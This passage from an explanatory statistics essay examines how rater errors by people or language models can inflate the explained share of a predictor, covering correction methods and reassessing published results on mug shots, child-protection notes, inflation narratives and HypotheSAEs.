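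Skirzyński and colleagues did this with machine-labelled concepts on real photographs. For 25 bird species, they compared a model trained on human descriptions of each picture with one whose concepts came from CLIP's similarity scores. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% with the human descriptions but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% with CLIP's concepts. These figures also come from a single training run. In a dataset of skin lesions, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with doctors' concepts but barely changed it with CLIP's (69.7% before and 68.8% after).

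As a control on the robot task, they replaced the machine-labelled models' graded scores with the models' own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did with the true answers, so the models had been using information in the exact scores that the yes/no answers don't contain. However, the CLIP-based model received scores near the extremes of its usual range in place of "yes" and "no", so part of its drop may reflect unfamiliar inputs rather than lost leakage.

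The drop in the share doesn't equal the inflation, because the weights were fitted to the leaky ratings. In the linear example, replacing those ratings with the labels took the share below its correct value. To find the correct share, the researcher has to fit a new regression using the labels.

### Subtracting the rater's error

People can label only a small part of a large test set, so statisticians have developed ways to combine a few labels with many ratings. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the researcher first calculates a result from the model's outputs on the unlabelled data. As *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains, the researcher then removes the bias with a "rectifier", an estimate of the error from the labelled data. For an average, the correction is

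$$\text{corrected average} = \bar r_{\text{all}} - (\bar r_{\text{labelled}} - \bar t_{\text{labelled}})$$

where the terms in brackets are the average rating and average reference label in the labelled sample.

The spot-check example shows how this removes a leak. The model labeled 32.8% of the high-scoring headlines and 24.8% of the low-scoring ones as mentioning surprise, while the true figure was 20% in both groups. Suppose the test set has 5,000 headlines in each group and people label 188 from each. On average, they will find that the model's figure is 12.8 points too high in the first group and 4.8 points too high in the second. Subtracting these errors gives 20% for both groups and removes the false 8-point gap.

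The researcher has to estimate the error separately for each group, because subtracting the overall average error of 8.8 points from both groups' rates would correct the overall rate but leave the false gap unchanged. The corrected gap is still uncertain, since 188 labels per group give only a rough estimate of the error. Its standard error is about 3 points, compared with 4.1 points if the researcher ignores the ratings and uses only the human labels. Using the ratings therefore reduces the standard error nearly as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

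Egami and colleagues developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It replaces each rating with a corrected value:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \frac{D_i}{\pi_i}\,(t_i - r_i)$$

Here *D* is 1 if people labelled headline *i* and 0 if they didn't, and π is the chance that the researcher selects that headline for labelling. If people label 400 of 10,000 headlines at random, π is 0.04. An unlabelled headline keeps its rating. A labelled headline that the model wrongly marked "present" gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.04 = −24, because each labelled headline stands for 25. Individual values can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average is correct in expectation however bad the rater is. The researcher can also label more headlines from the extremes, as long as π is known.

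In tests on 18 classification tasks with language-model labels, the method had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Its typical error was comparable to that of methods that offer no such guarantee. Carlson and Dell's *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) gives a general treatment of the same problem.

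According to Ludwig and colleagues, conclusions from a language model's measurements are valid if the researcher combines the model's outputs with a small validation sample. They say prediction instead requires that the model's training data not overlap with the researcher's sample, which the researcher can ensure through the choice of model and study design.

An explained share involves both conditions. The ratings need validation because they are measurements, even though the researcher judges them by how well they predict. If the rater has memorised which headlines went viral and this affects its answers, the resulting mistakes are rating errors, which a correction can remove like any others. The second condition matters for the benchmark if the predictor is itself a language model, because memorised outcomes would make the predictor look better than it is and make the hypotheses' share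 too low.

### From an average to an explained share

These corrections don't transfer directly to an explained share. *Using Imperfect Surrogates* covers regressions whose outcome is a text-based variable, whereas an explained share uses the ratings as predictors. A share also depends on squared quantities. Correcting each rating and then calculating an R² would give the wrong answer, because a value of −24 becomes 576 when squared.

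For one hypothesis, the researcher has to correct both the ratings' covariance with the prediction and their variance, because R² depends on both. In the linear example with a leak of 0.5 and no noise:

| What the researcher corrects | Covariance with *f* | Variance | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Covariance only | 0.50 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Variance only | 0.93 | 1.00 | 87% |
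| Both | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25% |

If a yes/no hypothesis is true for a proportion *p* of headlines, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so a corrected estimate of *p* also gives the variance.

With several hypotheses, the researcher also needs the covariance between each pair. Twenty hypotheses require 20 covariances with the prediction, 20 variances and 190 covariances between pairs. People have to label the same headlines for every hypothesis, since a pair's covariance depends on how often both are true of the same headline. If two hypotheses are nearly identical, small errors in these estimates can produce impossible results, such as a share below zero or above 100%.

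It is simpler to subtract the error from the share itself. The researcher calculates the share three times, with a new regression each time:

$$\text{corrected share} = S_{\text{ratings, all}} - (S_{\text{ratings, labelled}} - S_{\text{labels, labelled}})$$

The bracket is an estimate of the inflation. If people label 400 of 10,000 headlines at random and all the variables are normally distributed, the standard errors in the linear example are roughly:

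| Method | Share from ratings | Corrected share | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | 25% | 3.8 |
| Correcting a slight leak (λ = 0.1) | 34% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Correcting a larger leak (λ = 0.5) | 70% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Correcting a larger leak with random error | 39% | 25% | 3.6 |

The slight leak barely changes the agreement figures, but it is the easiest to correct. The ratings with this leak are so close to the labels that chance affects the shares computed from each in almost the same way, so the difference between the two shares is very precise. For the last rater, the correction is hardly better than discarding the ratings.

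### Using human labels alone

The easiest way to avoid a rater's leak is to leave its ratings out and calculate the share from the human labels. For one hypothesis and *n* labelled headlines, the standard error of R² in a large sample is approximately

$$\frac{2R(1-R^2)}{\sqrt n}$$

With a true R² of 0.25 and 400 labels, the standard error is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 20, or about 0.04. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 32%, which is narrow enough to rule out a published share of 70%. At ten seconds per label, one person can label all 400 in a little over an hour.

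The sample has to be much larger if the target is actual clicks, because clicks are noisy. Suppose people labelled 200 clicked and 200 unclicked headlines, and the regression on their labels has an AUC of 0.60 while the predictor has 0.70. The standard error of the first AUC is about 0.028. Dividing it by the predictor's gain over chance, 0.20, gives a standard error of 14 points for a share of 50%. Reducing that to 4 points would take about 5,000 headlines.

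Long lists also take a long time to label. As in a spot check, 20 hypotheses take more than 20 hours, and three times that if three people label each headline. A regression with 20 variables will also fit some of the noise. Even if none of the hypotheses were related to the prediction, the R² would be about 5% on average, so the researcher should test the regression on headlines it wasn't fitted to. Rare features are also a problem because a hypothesis that is true of 2% of headlines will have only about eight positive cases.

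This much labelling is still manageable for a final list of hypotheses, but not for a search through thousands of candidates. Labelling 400 headlines for each of the 3,296 candidates in the pipeline that Dell and Rambachan cite would take over 3,600 hours. A researcher can use a model's ratings for the search and collect human labels only for the hypotheses that survive.

### When the labels are wrong too

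All these methods treat the reference labels as true. Egami and colleagues warn that their method can be sensitive to inaccurate labels, and that getting accurate labels may not be feasible in some settings.

Random mistakes in the labels make the share too low. If two people label the same headlines and their labels correlate at 0.8, a share that should be 25% will come out at 20%. Dividing by 0.8 recovers the 25% if each person's mistakes are random and independent of the other's. A leak that both people share raises the correlation between their labels, so this adjustment can't remove it.

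Any leak in the reference labels carries over to the corrected share. In the earlier example of a shared leak, where people also mistook some teasing headlines for surprise, the correction replaces the model's rates with the labellers' rates, which are 28% and 21.6%. This removes only 1.6 of the 8 points in the false gap, and rating more headlines only makes the wrong estimate more precise. If the human labels in the linear example have a leak of 0.1, the corrected share settles at 34% instead of 25%.

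## How exposed are the published figures?

Readers of a published share usually have no reference labels to correct it with. But they can often find out who rated the inputs, what the raters saw and what they didn't know, which is enough to judge roughly how much leakage could matter.

### Human raters who saw the whole face

The 27% figure for mug shots is less exposed than it may seem, partly because one group of people named the features and another rated them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed online workers pairs of morphed faces and asked which face the algorithm predicted was more likely to be detained. With feedback and rewards for right answers, the workers went from slightly better than guessing to nearly 70% correct, and then described the difference in their own words. A separate group rated mug shots for the features these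 workers had named.

The raters therefore lacked the training that taught the first group to recognise high-risk faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan also left the naming to the workers, because researchers who look at such pairs might see their own ideas in them.

However, the raters saw the whole face. The words behind "well-groomed" included "tidy" and "clean", as opposed to "disheveled" and "sloppy". A rater might call a man with a black eye and a hostile stare sloppy even if his hair and clothes are neat. If judges detain such men more often, the rating leaks. "Heavy-faced" covers wide, round and puffy faces, which is closer to a physical measurement, so it probably leaves less room for a general impression.

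Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people to guess from mug shots whom the judge would detain, and paid them for accuracy. The guesses were only modestly accurate, and the algorithm remained highly predictive after adjusting for them. A rater's hunch about detention could therefore supply only a small part of the predictor's signal. This doesn't rule out leakage, because raters can also respond to cues that they don't connect with detention. The workers who studied the morphed pairs learned to see differences that they had not known were relevant.

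A better reason for confidence is that the two new features add little to the total. The previously known features alone explain 22.3% of the variation in predicted detention. They are age, gender, race, skin colour and how dominant, trustworthy, attractive and competent the person looks. Adding the two new features raises the figure to 27%, so the total would fall by less than five points even if their entire contribution were leakage. If the grooming ratings partly reflect attractiveness, the total hardly changes, because attractiveness is already one of the known features.

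A known feature such as "looks trustworthy" is itself the rater's overall impression, so it is hard to say what would make a rating wrong. Such a feature can explain part of the predictor without identifying what in the face produces the impression.

Random error in the ratings lowers the share. If it halved the measured contribution of the two new features, the correct total would be about 32%, which would still support Dell and Rambachan's conclusion that most of the signal the algorithm uses remains unnamed. Leakage that inflated the share would strengthen that conclusion, because the correct share would then be lower than the published one.

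Leakage matters more for the claim that each new feature is related to judges' decisions. Detention rates differ by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heavy faces. Both relationships remain after Ludwig and Mullainathan adjust for demographics and the known facial features. This adjustment removes leakage from the cues it includes, to the extent that the researchers measured them well, but not from cues it omits, such as a black eye or a stare.

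They also ran an experiment in which participants acted as judges. Participants saw a criminal record and a mug shot that the researchers had randomly morphed to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, and were more likely to detain the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced versions. This evidence doesn't depend on ratings of real defendants' faces, although, as noted earlier, the morphs themselves may contain a leak.

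### Broad themes in child protection notes

The 84% figure for case notes is harder to assess. It comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions in Multistage Systems*, a June 2026 working paper by Baron and four coauthors, including Rambachan. Rambachan's slides with Dell describe how the team found its themes but not how they were rated.

The study concerns investigators in Michigan who visit families and decide whether to open a case. Of these investigators, 36% outperformed an algorithm that used only structured data, and the way they used those data didn't explain their advantage. Baron and colleagues therefore trained a predictor of case opening on the investigators' notes. They grouped cases with similar risk according to administrative records, then gave a language model the notes with the highest and lowest predictions in each group. It named five themes:

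- corroborated harm or injury
- absent, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse
- exculpatory evidence that the child receives adequate care
- a caregiver's absence, an unstable placement or abandonment
- a caregiver involving the child in dangerous or exploitative conduct

Dell and Rambachan report in their lecture slides that the team calculated the 84% on held-out notes, but they don't say whether people or a language model rated those notes, whether the rater judged all five themes at once, or whether anyone compared the ratings with careful human labels. Slides have little room for such details, so the omission is not evidence of a fault.

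The wording of the themes is more informative. To call evidence "exculpatory", a rater has to judge which way it points, and to call it "ambiguous", a rater has to judge how strong the case is. A note might mention a faint bruise, a tidy kitchen and a child who says she feels safe. A rater who thinks the family is probably fine will more readily count the kitchen as exculpatory. If investigators tend not to open such cases, partly for reasons outside the five themes, leakage will raise the share.

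A small leak would noticeably inflate the explained share. Suppose the predictor has an AUC of 0.80, and each incriminating theme actually appears in 27% of the notes on opened cases and 15% of the others, with the figures reversed for exculpatory themes. If the themes are otherwise independent, correct ratings of all five give an AUC of 0.67, an explained share of 57%. If the rater also wrongly finds each incriminating theme in another 7% of the notes on opened cases, and each exculpatory theme in another 7% of the rest, the AUC rises to 0.75 and the share to 84%.

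If half the cases are opened, this rater is right 96.5% of the time on each theme, with a kappa of 0.90. These numbers are invented, and the real themes may well explain 84% without any leakage.

Even with a perfect rater, a share as high as 84% is less surprising for "corroborated harm or injury" than for a feature nobody had connected with the decision, because it is close to an official reason for opening a case. The feature is not purely a paraphrase of the label, though, since a case can be opened or closed for other reasons.

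The same investigator writes the notes and decides whether to open the case. Someone who has already decided to open it may record every bruise and leave out that the kitchen was tidy. The themes would then predict the decision partly because the decision shaped the notes. The ratings would be correct, so this isn't leakage as defined here, but the explained share would be weaker evidence of what led to the decision.

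The most interesting finding instead uses the themes to compare investigators. Higher-performing investigators were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record evidence of adequate care, and 7.3 points more likely to record ambiguous or contradictory evidence. Dell and Rambachan suggest that better investigators report disconfirming evidence more often, a classic remedy for confirmation bias. But if these investigators also write longer or clearer notes, a rater may find more of the evidence in them. That would widen the difference between investigators even if the rater's mistakes were unrelated to case opening. The 84% figure therefore doesn't validate this comparison, which needs a separate check.

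The 84% and the 27% come from studies with different targets and measures, so they don't show that case notes are easier to explain than faces. The choice of measure can make a large difference by itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the mug shot alone accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in detention, depending on whether they use AUC or R².

### When ratings explain less than the features behind them

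Dell and Rambachan's reanalysis of inflation narratives has an unusual advantage, because it compares the ratings with two other measurements of the same texts. Andre and colleagues had asked people to explain the inflation surge of 2021–22 in their own words, and human coders turned the answers into 479 variables. Dell and Rambachan used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 internal features that predict a respondent's inflation expectations, and a language model named them. On 589 held-out responses, the results were:

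| Information in the regression | R² | Gain over structured variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ten structured variables | 0.108 | – |
| The same, plus 20 named concepts | 0.147 | 0.039 |
| The same, plus the 20 internal features | 0.167 | 0.059 |
| The same, plus 479 hand-coded variables | 0.184 | 0.076 |

The internal features recover 77% of the hand-coding's gain, and the named concepts recover 51%. This drop doesn't rule out leakage, because the names may lose more signal than that while the rater adds signal from elsewhere.

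For example, perfect ratings of the 20 names might gain only 0.025. Leakage of 0.014 would then bring the ratings to the observed 0.039, still well short of the internal features, and the correct share would be 33%. The features also don't set an upper limit on what ratings can predict, because a rater reads the whole response, including what the 20 features leave out.

The slides don't identify the rater, human or model, or include the rating instructions. They do show how strongly each concept correlates with its closest hand-coded variable. Concepts about monetary policy, the energy crisis, government spending and supply chains correlate well, so the human codes could serve as rough reference labels for them. If the "supply chains" ratings predicted expectations much better than the matching human codes did, that would be a reason to suspect a leak.

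Other concepts, such as blaming Biden (particularly by a nickname), pipeline shutdowns, and government "giveaways", predict expectations but have no close equivalent in the hand-coding. They may be real discoveries that the original coding scheme missed. But the human codes can't be used to check them, and a respondent's hostility to the government could easily influence some of the ratings.

Leakage is a greater risk for "giveaways" than for a nickname, because a rater can check for a nickname by looking for the word, while "giveaways" expresses a judgment about spending. A rater might answer "yes" when an angry response mentions stimulus payments and "no" when a neutral one does. If angry respondents expect higher inflation, the concept's measured predictive power will partly reflect their anger.

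The hand-coding is also an imperfect benchmark. The people who produced it read every response, so their codes could contain leakage too. This would make the hand-coding look more predictive than it should and lower the 51%. But a regression with 489 variables and at most 2,362 responses may fit a lot of noise and predict poorly on new data, which would make the benchmark too weak and raise the 51%.

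The figures are also subject to sampling error. With 589 responses, an R² of 0.147 has a standard error of about 0.027, which is larger than the 0.020 difference between the named concepts and the internal features. Both were tested on the same responses, so the difference is more precise than that standard error suggests, but the 51% and 77% are still rough estimates.

### Counting significant hypotheses

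One of the headline results for HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues' method, is that 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant on held-out data. This is a count rather than an explained share, but it relies on GPT-4o-mini's ratings in the same way.

Giving the model one property at a time, hiding the outcome and asking for a yes or no are sensible precautions. The instruction to say "no" when uncertain should also prevent some false positives on borderline texts. But it may cause false negatives, which can also leak information if the rater is more certain about some kinds of text than others.

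With large test sets, however, even a very small leak is enough to make a difference significant. Suppose we divide the 10,000 held-out Yelp reviews into a better-rated and a worse-rated half, and a hypothesis is true of 20% of each. If the rater wrongly answers "yes" for another 3% of the better-rated half and makes no other mistakes, it is right 98.5% of the time. The resulting three-point gap would still be significant after a correction for 60 tests. The count of 45 therefore shows that few of the relationships are due to chance, but not that the named features are responsible for them.

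The choice of wording is a less obvious source of leakage, because the method keeps the candidate whose ratings best match the internal feature. Suppose a feature responds both to headlines that mention surprise and to headlines that tease, but every candidate wording refers only to surprise. If one wording leads GPT-4o-mini to rate teasing headlines "yes" as well, the method will choose it because its ratings will match the feature best.

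This step never uses the clicks directly, but the method had already picked these features because they predict the outcome. Ratings that follow a feature beyond its stated name therefore tend to predict the outcome too. A close match between the ratings and a feature is evidence that the rater recovers the feature, which is different from applying the definition that readers see.

The distinction also matters for *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to describe the preferences in human feedback data. If the share of the preference signal is calculated from the internal features, no rater is involved, so rating mistakes can't inflate it. But that share measures how much of the signal the features capture, and readers see only the features' names. If a feature called "informal tone" also responds to jokes, readers will attribute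 the effect of both to informality.

A share calculated from ratings of the names is closer to what readers want to know, but it is open to leakage. Language models are particularly risky raters because developers commonly train them on human preferences, so a model may be able to predict fairly well which answer people liked before it rates whether the tone is informal. The inflation data show how much can depend on which kind of share a paper reports.

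### The cases side by side

For the case notes and the inflation answers, "not stated" refers to Dell and Rambachan's slides.

| Result | Rater | Kept from the rater | Reported checks | Probable effect of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug shots: 27% of the variation in the predictor | People who had not named the features | The morphed pairs used to find the features | Held-out photos, adjustment for known features, experiment with morphed faces | Raises the share, but by less than 5 points through the two new features |
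| Case notes: about 84% of the AUC gain | Not stated | Not stated | Held-out notes | Raises the share, possibly by a lot |
| Inflation answers: 51% of the hand-coding's gain | Not stated | Not stated | Held-out responses, comparison with internal features and hand-coding | Raises the share if the concept ratings leak, lowers it if the hand-coding does |
| HypotheSAEs: 45 of 60 hypotheses significant | GPT-4o-mini | The outcome and the other hypotheses | Held-out texts, comparison of ratings with internal features | Makes some hypotheses significant for the wrong reason |
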